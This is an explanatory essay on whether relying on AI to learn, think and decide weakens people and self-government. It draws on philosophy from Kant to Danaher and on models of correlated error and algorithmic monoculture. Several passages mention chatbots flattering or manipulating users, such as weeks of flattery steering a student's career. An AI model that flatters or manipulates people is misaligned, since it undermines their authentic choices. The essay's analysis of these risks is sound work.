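# Does relying on AI to learn, think and decide weaken people and their capacity to govern themselves?

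## What the concern claims and the terms it uses

People have long handed some of their thinking to tools and other people, for example by writing shopping lists or paying accountants to do their taxes. General-purpose AI systems, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take on a much wider range of mental work, including drafting essays, explaining homework, comparing job offers, summarising the news and assessing whether a claim is true. Researchers, educators and public bodies now worry that people who rely on these systems will become worse at thinking without them, and that a society of such people will become worse at governing itself.

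The concern joins four claims into a chain:

1. Delegation: people hand AI systems part of their learning, thinking, deciding and judging of what is true.
2. Weakening: the capacities or habits that people stop exercising decline, or never form.
3. Spread: so many people weaken in similar ways that the variety of ideas falls and people begin to make the same mistakes at the same time.
4. Self-governance: citizens in such a society become collectively worse at forming judgements, settling disputes, and directing and correcting their institutions.

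Each claim can be false even if the ones before it are true. People might delegate a lot, but mostly chores that never taught them much. They might spend the effort they save on harder thinking, in which case their abilities wouldn't weaken. They might use different systems for different purposes, so that their habits and errors differ. And self-governance might still work because courts, opposition parties, newspapers and expert agencies catch mistakes that most citizens miss. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

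Some of the harm could also occur without every step in the chain. If a million people accept the same suggested wording, published writing becomes more alike, even if they can all still write well alone. Converging texts therefore don't show that anyone has lost a skill.

Official and expert bodies took up the concern in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, has a section on risks to human autonomy. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. According to the United Nations (2026), its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, assess the science without prescribing policy, and will deliver their first comprehensive report in 2027. In July 2026, the panel warned in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent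 International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) that AI can undermine critical thinking when it replaces mental effort, and can erode the shared reality on which democratic debate depends. Anderson and Rainie (2026) canvassed a non-random group of 386 experts for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, an April report from Elon University. The experts worried most about the loss of human agency.

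Anderson came closest to stating the whole chain in Elon University's news release *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026). Summarising what experts fear, she described a drift that looks like progress but gradually weakens human judgement, shared truth and the social fabric behind self-government. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed studies, found early evidence on individual skill and judgement but called the wider social effects "highly speculative".

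### Autonomy and cognitive resilience

Autonomy here means self-rule, the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Bengio and colleagues divide it into authenticity and agency, and say both depend on competence.

Competence covers understanding, planning and self-regulation. A couple choosing a mortgage have it if they know how a rise in interest rates would change their payments and can hold off signing until they have compared offers. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. A student who picks nursing because she likes looking after people is choosing authentically, but she may not be if a chatbot has spent weeks flattering her into it. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out a choice. A tenant who decides to contest a rent increase has it only if some office will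 hear the complaint.

AI can affect these parts differently. An immigrant who translates a benefits form with a chatbot gains agency, but her competence in the language stays the same. A borrower may understand his finances perfectly and still lose agency if a bank's software rejects him and he cannot appeal. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people's interactions with AI, so a study usually measures one part of it, for example with an exam score or the share of wrong suggestions that people accept.

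Cognitive resilience is the ability to keep reasoning and judging well when AI is absent, wrong or misleading. The term has begun to appear in policy writing. Shafiabady argues in the opinion essay *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience* that societies depend on cognitive resilience and that governments should protect it. AI's absence, errors and misleading output make different demands, so a person could handle one well and another badly. An accountant whose software goes down has to be able to do the work herself. If the software is running but makes a mistake, she has to notice, which may take less skill than doing the whole job but takes steady attention. If the mistake comes in fluent prose that agrees with what she already believed, she has to be willing to doubt it.

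### What can happen to a skill

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool or another person to save effort. The term carries no verdict. Offloading can free attention for other things, as Bengio and colleagues note, though they also point to research on possible long-term effects on skills. Public debate tends to run several of those effects together. Take the skill of checking a news story against its original source:

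- An editor who checked stories for twenty years leaves the job to AI, and a few years later she is slow at it and misses things. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice.
- A student who has always had AI summaries never learns how to check. This is non-acquisition: AI did the work that would have taught the skill.
- A manager knows perfectly well how to check but no longer bothers, because the answer on the screen looks fine. The ability is intact and the habit has gone. In the extreme case, cognitive surrender, a person adopts the AI's answer as their own judgement with little or no checking.
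- A reader checks the story, finds an error and reports it to an agency that relied on it, where nobody can change the automated decision. She has kept both skill and habit. What she has lost is influence.

An exam might reveal the editor's and the student's problems. It would probably miss the manager's, because he will make an effort in an exam that he doesn't make at his desk, and it could not detect the reader's. To fix these problems, the editor needs practice, the student needs teaching, the manager needs a reason to check, and the reader needs a right of appeal. The student's problem is harder to study than the editor's because there is no earlier, better performance to compare with, so researchers need another group of students who learned without AI.

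Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to discount evidence against it. In aviation and monitoring work, where the systems were often not AI, people overlooked problems that the system failed to flag and acted on advice that was wrong. They may miss the cues that point to an error, or they may assume that the system's judgement is better than their own. That assumption is often reasonable, and deferring to a system that is right more often than you are is a bias only if you dismiss signs that it is wrong this time. Even experts who would have reached the right answer alone can show this bias.

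Two more terms describe groups. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of what a group writes, thinks or chooses. It threatens societal diversity, which is the variety of beliefs, methods, styles and ways of life in a society. The UN panel links this risk to the concentration of AI development, because systems that learn from the same consolidated data may reproduce dominant languages and perspectives. Correlated error occurs when many people make the same mistake at once because they share a source. Suppose 1,000 people each get one question in ten wrong, independently of one another. On a typical question, about 100 of them are wrong and the other 900 can correct them. If all 1,000 instead copy one AI system that also gets one question in ten wrong, their average error rate stays the same, but they are all wrong on the same questions, so nobody in the group can correct the others.

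### How many people use AI

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations panel. CTV News reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had passed one billion active users, after reaching 900 million weekly users in late February. OpenAI has since put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Daniel Walker pointed out in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) that this count can include the same person more than once if they use several accounts or devices.

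Some of this use replaces older ways of finding things out. ChatGPT's search-like queries have reached roughly 20% of Google's volume, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes an interview OpenAI's Adam Fry gave to the publication Big Technology. The figure is OpenAI's own and depends on what the company counts as a search.

AI use is very uneven. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than 50% of the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 US adults over the summer and found that 45% of workers used AI for their jobs at least once a month. Workers with more education, income and seniority reported saving much more time. Many of the heavier users at work have thus already learned their trade, so they mainly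 risk deskilling, while students mainly risk non-acquisition.

Enough people use AI that they could be delegating their thinking on a huge scale, but user counts don't measure how much they delegate. A weekly user may have asked only for a recipe. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a Gallup survey report, found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort. People may misjudge their own effort, but the finding is a reason not to assume that whenever AI saves people time, they think less.

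### Why the cost is a net cost

Delegation also has benefits, and a fair account of its harm has to subtract them. The most obvious benefit is saved time. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, a third of US workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour a week or more. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, also for Gallup, found that workers who use AI report gains in speed and creativity, though they are more likely to hold good jobs already. AI can also widen access to services. The UN panel describes health workers in Rwanda who responded well to a clinical support tool that translates to and from Kinyarwanda, and a programme in India that used AI to screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. AI's answers are also often better than those people would have reached alone or the guesses they would have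 settled for.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a real loss of skill can coexist with a net gain. Suppose a person scores 70 on some task without AI. With AI the score rises to 85, but after a year of relying on it the person would score only 60 alone. If *p* is the share of occasions on which the AI is available and working properly, the average score is

85*p* + 60(1 − *p*),

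which is higher than the original 70 whenever *p* is above 0.4. For an everyday task, that bar is low.

The sum leaves out several things. The times when AI is unavailable may be the ones that matter most, such as an emergency during an outage. An average for one person doesn't show whether thousands of others are making the same mistake on the same day. The gains and losses may also fall on different people. A worker saves an hour now, while the harm from a trainee never learning the job falls years later on the people who need it done well.

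### Research terms

Most of the evidence on these questions turns on a few ideas from statistics and research design.

A correlation is a tendency of two measures to rise and fall together, or for one to rise as the other falls. A correlation alone does not show whether one causes the other. If heavy AI users score lower on a reasoning test, AI may have weakened their reasoning, or people who dislike reasoning may use AI more often. A third factor, such as tiredness or workload, could also cause both the heavy use and the low scores.

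A randomised experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to use AI or not. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in motivation, prior ability and everything else, so a clear difference between them afterwards is most likely due to the AI.

An unassisted test is one that people take without AI, after a period of working with it, to measure what they can do themselves. The UN panel describes an experiment in which secondary school students in Türkiye who used an ordinary chatbot did better at mathematics practice than students without one, but did worse when researchers assessed them later. Researchers who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that the chatbot helped.

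Studies use tests with different scales, so researchers often express an effect in standard deviations (SD). They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the SD, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If exam marks have an SD of 10 points and the AI group averages 2 points less than the comparison group, the effect is −0.2 SD. If the marks follow the usual bell-shaped curve, a drop of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile, meaning that about 42% of classmates score lower.

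Researchers often can't randomise who uses AI, because hospitals, schools and firms decide for themselves when to adopt it. They may then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among adopters with the change among non-adopters. If doctors at hospitals that adopt AI go from finding 30% of some abnormality unaided to finding 26%, while doctors elsewhere go from 29% to 28%, the adopters fell by 4 points and the others by 1, so the estimated effect is −3 points. This estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. If the adopting hospitals bought the software because their most experienced doctors were leaving, AI did not cause part of the 3-point difference.

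## Philosophical arguments about thinking for oneself

An unassisted test can show that someone reasons worse without AI, but not whether that matters when AI is nearly always available and usually right. Philosophers argued over a version of this question long before computers existed, because people could already rely on a priest, custom or government instead of thinking for themselves. Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and Alexis de Tocqueville all held that people lose something this way even when the guidance is good, though each described a different loss.

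### The case for thinking for oneself

Kant, in *An Answer to the Question: "What is Enlightenment?"* (1784), defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He called it self-incurred when people have the understanding but lack the courage to use it. His examples were a book that understands for him, a spiritual adviser who has a conscience for him and a doctor who judges his diet for him. "I need not think, so long as I can pay," he wrote. His argument runs roughly as follows:

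1. Thinking for oneself takes effort and nerve, so most people gladly let others do it.
2. The "guardians" who take over the job teach people that managing without them is dangerous.
3. People who never make the attempt never learn, like children who always walk in leading-strings.
4. So a convenience hardens into a real inability, and the guardians stay in charge.

These steps are about consequences, but Kant also objected on principle. He thought people have a vocation to think freely, and that renouncing enlightenment completely violates "the sacred rights of mankind". For him, independent thought is therefore good in itself and close to a duty. But he didn't ask people to exercise it all the time. He allowed a person to postpone enlightenment for a while, and he held that an officer on duty must obey and a citizen must pay his taxes, provided both are free to publish their criticisms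 to the whole reading public.

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a person who follows a custom only because it is the custom makes no choice, even if the custom is good and suits her. He held that people exercise perception, judgement and moral preference only in choosing, and that these powers, like muscles, are "improved only by being used". He concluded that even good guidance leaves her undeveloped if she merely goes along with it. He then imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and try court cases, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the ordinary men and women of his day for them. For Mill, then, developed faculties are part of what makes a life good, whatever else they produce.

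Mill gives a second argument, based on results, in the chapter, which also circulates separately as *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*. He argues that because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, a society needs different "experiments of living" to find out in practice which ways of life are worth having. If everyone takes the same advice, there are fewer experiments. He qualifies the argument by calling diversity a good until mankind becomes much better at recognising all sides of the truth. Someone who expects AI to bring that improvement could accept his premises and still see less need for variety.

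Mill's argument about faculties has a different weak point. It assumes that a person who takes guidance makes no choice. A woman who asks a chatbot for five possible careers and spends a month weighing them has used her judgement more than one who takes up her mother's trade without considering others. The argument would apply to the first woman only if she stopped weighing the options herself.

In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville feared that democracies were open to a new, gentle kind of despotism. Citizens who are equal and absorbed in family and business leave public affairs to a central power, and because it is mild and looks after their needs, they let it manage more and more. Tocqueville thought people keep up the habit of governing themselves mainly through small, daily decisions, and he considered freedom more necessary in little things than in great ones. A government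 that takes over those small decisions can therefore leave citizens unfit to govern themselves, even as it spares them a great deal of trouble. They still vote every few years, but they can hardly be expected to choose their rulers well.

Tocqueville valued independence largely because it helps sustain a free society, though he also found its loss degrading and compared a nation that had lost it to a flock with the government as its shepherd. His argument comes closest to covering every step from delegating decisions to weakened self-government, but it also depends most on facts he couldn't check. If people who delegate their small decisions turn out to be as capable in public life as anyone else, his argument fails, whereas Kant could still say that they had neglected a duty.

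### Writing, experts and notebooks

The best-known early warning about a thinking tool is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells of the god Theuth offering writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will make learners forgetful, because they will trust external marks and stop practising their memory, and that they will seem to know a great deal while knowing little.

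Thamus's warning now looks exaggerated. He had a point about memory, since few people today can recite an epic poem. But he overlooked what writing would let people do, such as compare two accounts of the same event, follow a proof too long to hold in mind, or preserve ideas like his own warning, which survives only because Plato wrote it down. The story is a good reason to distrust anyone who lists the skills a new tool will displace and ignores the ones it will make possible. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to turn out as well as writing did. Writing mostly took over remembering, and people still had to compose arguments and follow them. AI can do both of those jobs, so we can infer little from the success of writing about the effects of a tool that can take over reasoning.

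In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) attacked the ideal of independent thought. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, but he had no evidence of his own for either belief. Nearly everyone is in this position about nearly everything they believe. Hardwig argued that such beliefs can still be rational. If person A has evidence for a claim, person B can rationally believe it without any evidence for it, provided B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons, for instance because A has studied the matter at length. This holds even though B may be unable to repeat, assess or even understand A's inquiry. Otherwise, Hardwig argued, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, because each of them could check a smaller share of it.

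Hardwig went further and said that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. In his view, a patient whose doctors disagree faces a hard choice, but should not read up on the illness and make his own diagnosis. Hardwig rejected the model he saw expressed in Kant's maxim "think for oneself", calling it a romantic ideal. He argued that anyone who followed it in everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

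Hardwig's argument is hard to resist as an account of factual knowledge, but it conflicts with Kant and Mill less than it seems to. Hardwig limited it to claims for which there is evidence. A cardiologist can tell a patient the odds that an operation will succeed, but she has no comparable expertise on whether two more years of life are worth a painful recovery to him. Kant had that kind of question in mind when he mocked people who hire a conscience. His definition of self-incurred immaturity also exempts people who lack the understanding to judge for themselves. A patient who defers to the cardiologist because he doesn't know cardiology is therefore not immature in Kant's sense, though he may be if he lets her decide what he should value in life.

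Hardwig's condition also applies to AI. People need good reasons to think that a chatbot knows the answer, such as a record of accurate answers to similar questions rather than its fluency. In *Authority*, Willard (1990) agreed that it is presumptively rational for public decision-makers to rely on experts, and that nobody can fairly demand that individuals master every complex field. But he also pointed out that deference tends to close off debate. If every citizen defers, even for good reasons, there may be little public debate left.

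A more radical reply is that a person who thinks with a tool has not handed over any thinking. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players press a button to turn a shape on the screen, partly to find out whether it fits. Turning it by 90 degrees this way takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the head takes about 1,000. Clark and Chalmers proposed that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

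Clark and Chalmers applied the idea to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there, while Otto looks up the address first. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. To play this role, a tool must meet conditions that *Enacting Media*, a paper on media and cognition, summarises as reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility.

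If Clark and Chalmers are right, an unassisted test is a strange way to measure someone's mind. They argue that when a person and a tool work as one system, taking away the tool lowers the system's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. Otto would do badly at finding museums without his notebook, as Inga would without part of her brain. By the same reasoning, a student who writes well with AI and badly without it would have a mind that works well, and testing her without AI would measure only part of it.

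Clark has since written about generative AI, which produces text and images. In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024), Clark stressed how chatbots differ from brains, which predict what they will sense in order to guide action. That difference need not undermine the extended mind thesis, since a notebook isn't much like a brain either. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Clark argued that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of themselves and their tools, and now need to learn what to trust and when.

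Otto's notebook is a poor model for a chatbot in some respects, however, because Otto wrote the entries himself and nobody else changes them. A chatbot gives its users claims they have never considered, and its maker can change how it answers. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, therefore coined the term "midtended" cognition for thinking that falls between what people direct themselves and what they extend into a tool. If software suggests the next sentence while a writer is still deciding what she means, the suggestion can change what she means, and the thought may then be less authentically hers even if she loses no skill.

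Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about where the mind ends, people could still have extended minds that are easy to mislead. Clark and Chalmers imagined a Twin Otto who walks to 51st Street because his notebook wrongly places the museum there. On their account the mistake is part of his mind, and since he consults the notebook as automatically as Inga consults her memory, he has no reason to stop and check. The ready trust that helps make a tool part of the mind is very close to cognitive surrender when the tool is wrong.

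### Does the concern prove too much?

The concern about AI looks vulnerable to the objection that it proves too much, because its premises would also establish something plainly false. If handing one's thinking to something else is harmful, then relying on books, doctors and civil servants is harmful too, yet hardly anyone believes that people would govern themselves better without them. Kant can't easily reject the comparison, since the book and the doctor are his own examples.

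The objection defeats the claim that all delegation is a loss, but not the narrower concern about certain kinds of delegation. Kant's officer obeys orders on duty and criticises them in print. Hardwig relies on experts but says he chooses where to establish his intellectual autonomy. Both delegate some of their thinking and keep enough practice and freedom to question the arrangement. People who worry about AI have to show that relying on it makes that practice and freedom harder to keep than relying on books and doctors does. They usually point to AI's breadth, its few suppliers, the way it fits answers to the user and the difficulty of inspecting its reasoning.

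The strongest reason to think that relying on AI will weaken individuals is the breadth of tasks it can do. Someone who hires an accountant to do her taxes still plans her own holidays, writes her own letters and settles her own quarrels. If Mill is right that judgement grows with use, she still has plenty of chances to exercise hers. A general-purpose assistant can help with all of these tasks, including the small decisions that Tocqueville considered so important. Breadth also affects how people check what they are told. Hardwig's patient could ask other physicians about a cardiologist, but if one assistant explains his symptoms, recommends the specialist and summarises the research on the treatment, he is relying on a single source for all three. These effects depend on how much people delegate, though, and even heavy users may not lose any practice that mattered. Whether calculators and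 satellite navigation weakened the skills they replaced is an empirical question.

The small number of AI suppliers adds almost nothing to the worry that individuals will lose practice at thinking. Someone who switched between fifty independent chatbots and never thought for himself would be just as out of practice as someone who used only one. Concentration matters for diversity across society and for power. It threatens Mill's experiments of living, because a few companies' choices about what counts as sensible advice could reach a very large number of people. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, describes human and machine thinking merging on terms that a few powerful people and organisations are already setting. Reliance on books and doctors is only a partial precedent for this. Doctors also learn from shared textbooks and can all be wrong together,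 but thousands of them see patients separately, and some notice when a treatment fails. How much independence a group needs to correct its errors is a question for formal models of group accuracy.

Answers tailored to each user are a weaker basis for the concern. Socrates complains in the *Phaedrus* that written words can't answer questions, but a chatbot can. It can also find out where a student went wrong and explain the point differently, which may exercise her judgement more than a textbook that gives every reader the same words. Tailoring becomes a problem if it is meant to please her or sell her something, but courtiers and salesmen tailored their advice long before AI, and Kant's paid spiritual adviser had good reason to do the same. The main change with AI is that a flatterer is now affordable for everyone. This complaint also partly conflicts with the one about AI having few suppliers,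 because answers that really differ from user to user should preserve some variety. A critic who makes both complaints has to explain how users can receive different flattery and still end up thinking alike, perhaps because only the tone of the advice varies.

People relied on reasoning they couldn't inspect long before AI. Hardwig couldn't inspect the mathematics behind relativity, and he thought he might never be able to learn it. But he required the chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. When a system has learned its own rules from data, even its developers may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. For many private questions, a good track record could make up for this, much as people can sensibly take a drug that works before anyone knows how it works. A track record is less satisfying when the answer has the force of law, because the person subject to it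 did not choose to rely on the system.

### Effective rule without legitimacy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher developed this last point into an argument about government. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. For example, a tax office is already partly algocratic if it lets software choose whom to audit.

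Danaher's question is whether such a system can be legitimate, meaning that it has the right to exercise coercive authority over people. He takes a mixed view, on which legitimacy depends both on good results and on a fair procedure. A court that mistreated witnesses would lack it even if mistreatment led to more accurate verdicts, and so would a court that treated everyone respectfully and reached terrible decisions. He then argues:

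1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. So reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is room on the shelves. The method wastes less, and workers understand its purpose, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. He fears that public institutions could gradually end up in the same condition as they adopt one useful system after another. He thinks citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors that lead a system to pick out one person and not another. Knowing roughly what the system is for isn't enough, but they needn't understand every line of code. Trade secrets, machine learning and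 the way programs build on other programs make this scrutiny difficult.

Danaher accepts that the algorithms can beat human experts at some predictions, help understaffed agencies catch tax evaders and perhaps reduce bias, so he doesn't recommend blocking them. His argument also doesn't depend on anyone's abilities declining. Citizens could reason as well as ever and still be unable to take part, like the reader in the earlier example who found an error and couldn't get anyone to correct it.

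Danaher also anticipates the objection that citizens already defer to experts they don't understand. He replies that this is a compromise worth overcoming if we can, but if Hardwig is right, no modern society can. His reply also makes the available remedies look poor. If experts review the algorithms, citizens defer to the experts, and if every citizen gets an AI assistant to explain the government's AI, they defer to the assistant. Danaher noted that strong players could be a handicap in the human-computer chess teams of the time because they second-guessed the machine too often. Much of existing government is also deficient by his standard, so the objection that his argument proves too much returns. A weaker first premise, on which incomprehensible decisions lose some legitimacy and need a stronger justification, avoids most of this difficulty.

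*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) raises a different objection, that opacity alone doesn't remove legitimacy. On this view, human rulers who hide their reasons undermine their legitimacy because they violate duties they owe to the public and rights the public holds against them. Algorithms don't seem to owe such duties, so the usual standards apply to them with less force, and critics of algocracy need another basis for their case.

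The reply is persuasive about the software, but a government department still has its duties after it installs a program. Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's payments on a computer's recommendation and can't tell her why. The office, unlike the program, owed her a reason she could contest and an official with the power to reverse the decision. On this reading, the legitimacy of algorithmic government depends less on how many citizens could follow the calculations than on whether someone like her can appeal and win.

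## Models of how individual reliance becomes a collective loss

Advice from AI can improve each person's decisions while making their group's decisions worse. Mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have built models that show how. These models work out what would follow from certain assumptions, but they can't establish that it is happening. Their value depends on how well the assumptions fit the way people use AI.

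### Votes that stop being independent

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance *p* of choosing correctly, and they vote independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If *p* is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and its chance of doing so approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

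If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, about 551 of them vote correctly on average, and chance typically moves that number by about 16 in either direction. A majority needs 501 votes, so the group is wrong only if the number of correct votes falls about 50 below average, more than three times the typical variation. The majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose 400 of these voters copy an AI adviser that is right 80% of the time, while the other 601 go on judging for themselves. Average accuracy rises from 55% to (400 × 0.80 + 601 × 0.55) / 1,001, or about 65%. But when the adviser is wrong, all 400 are wrong together, and the majority can be right only if at least 501 of the other 601 vote correctly. On average about 331 of them do, so this practically never happens. When the adviser is right, only 101 of the 601 need to vote correctly, and at least that many practically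 always do. The majority is therefore right about 80% of the time. Although no voter's judgment has worsened, the majority's error rate has risen from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5.

The damage starts with far fewer followers:

| Voters who copy the adviser | Average accuracy of a voter | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 56.2% | 98.6% |
| 100 | 57.5% | 87.4% |
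| 200 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 400 | 65.0% | 80.0% |

With 200 followers, four voters in five still think for themselves, yet the adviser already decides almost every vote.

A sufficiently accurate adviser reverses the result. With 400 followers, the majority is right whenever the adviser is, so the group gains if the adviser errs less often than the independent majority, which is wrong about once in 1,300 votes. An adviser that errs once in 10,000 votes would make the group more reliable. The threshold is so high only because the majority of 1,001 independent voters is so accurate. The majority of a committee of 11 people with the same ability is right only about 63% of the time, so the committee would do better if all its members copied the adviser that is right 80% of the time. And if a popular misconception left each of the 1,001 voters only 45% likely to be right, their independent majority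 would be right about 0.1% of the time, but having 400 of them follow the 80% adviser would raise that to about 80%.

The number of advisers matters too. If the 400 followers were divided evenly among five advisers, each independently right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. Five chatbots that make the same mistakes would help much less, and measurements suggest that different AI models often produce similar outputs.

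The calculation assumes that voters judge independently, which real voters never did. They read the same newspapers and listen to the same friends, so an electorate without AI is less reliable than the 99.9% figure suggests and has less reliability to lose. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a bridge will hold. It applies much less clearly to whether the town should spend its money on a bridge or a school.

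### Diversity in problem-solving

Many groups have to search for a good answer among thousands of possibilities, and they do badly if all their members get stuck on the same answer. Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled this kind of search in 2004 and summed up their conclusion as "diversity trumps ability".

In Hong and Page's simulation, 2,000 positions form a circle, and each has a value. A problem-solver is a short program with three different step sizes between 1 and 20, in a fixed order. It looks ahead by its first step, moves there if the value is higher, then tries its next step, and stops when none of the three leads to an improvement. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 such programs. They found that a team of ten programs chosen at random did better than a team of the ten that performed best alone. They explained that the best programs are similar, so they can't help each other much. When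 the mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation for *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), three of her ten best programs used the steps 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, so all three get stuck at the same positions.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which Thompson called "little more than a straightforward restatement of its hypotheses". It assumes that every problem-solver sometimes fails alone and that at least one of them can improve on any solution except the best one. A team that contains every type therefore always succeeds, while a team of copies of the best type sometimes fails. With six types, for instance, the proof compares fifty problem-solvers drawn at random with the best fifty out of 10,000, who will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same one. Thompson rejected Page's use of the theorem as hiring advice because an employer can't hire fifty copies of one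 applicant.

Thompson also built teams with the highest possible diversity score and found that they did worse than the median random team. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, was helping. Her test is weaker than it looks because the score, which came from Hong and Page, treats the step lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, even though programs using them get stuck at the same positions. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, rejects her criticisms of the theorem but credits her discussion of randomness.

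The assumption that makes the theorem useless for recruitment fits AI fairly well. Thompson remarked that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten people would be unlikely to. A million people who consult one chatbot are closer to her ten algorithms than a million people who consult their own friends, though chatbots vary their answers and users ask different questions. The model also works only if everyone can recognise an improvement when they see it. Engineers can often agree that one design is lighter than another, but when voters disagree about which policy is better, as they often do, a variety of proposals may only add to the disagreement.

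### One algorithm for every employer

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, explained why members of a group might share an adviser even when sharing it harms the group. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants and choose in random order. Each can rank the applicants with its own human evaluators or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, including its mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both used human evaluators.

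As a made-up example, suppose one applicant is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. Human evaluators recognise her 60% of the time and the algorithm 80%.

- If both firms use human evaluators, both miss her 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). One of them hires her the other 84% of the time, so each firm has a 42% chance.
- If only one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 56%, and the other firm's falls to 36%.
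- If both switch, they miss her together 20% of the time, and each has a 40% chance.

The second firm prefers 40% to 36%, so it switches too, and both end up worse off than when they started.

The result depends on people making independent mistakes while the algorithm makes the same mistake everywhere. Evaluators who share a prejudice against a certain accent already make the same mistake, so they are a monoculture without the algorithm. The algorithm's advantage must also be modest. In this example, an algorithm that recognised her more than 84% of the time would leave both firms better off. Any loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there, but it leaves open whether the same holds in other models.

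However, one person can suffer a serious loss that doesn't show up in overall welfare. If the outstanding applicant applies to five firms with independent evaluators, there is about a 1% chance that all five miss her. If the five firms share the algorithm, that chance rises to 20%, and applying to more firms that use it won't help her.

### Knowledge that narrows or stops growing

A shared source can also change which ideas people encounter. Andrew Peterson introduced the term "knowledge collapse" in 2024. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes the loop behind it, in which chatbots give answers near the centre of what they learned, people who rely on them mostly encounter those ideas, and what those people write then helps to train the next chatbots.

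Even a single pass through a system can greatly narrow the spread of ideas. If ideas follow a bell curve and the system keeps only those within one standard deviation of the average, about 68% of them remain, but their spread is little more than half the original.

The learners in Peterson's model can resist this. Each can pay full price to draw on the whole range of knowledge or choose a cheaper AI-assisted version that leaves out rare ideas, and they pay more if they think those ideas are worth it. When he made the AI version 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than without the discount. This result depends most on the assumption that AI leaves out rare ideas. A chatbot that explains a minority view to someone who would never have opened a specialist book broadens her knowledge. The result also depends on how quickly people notice what they are missing,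 which is hard when they have never seen it.

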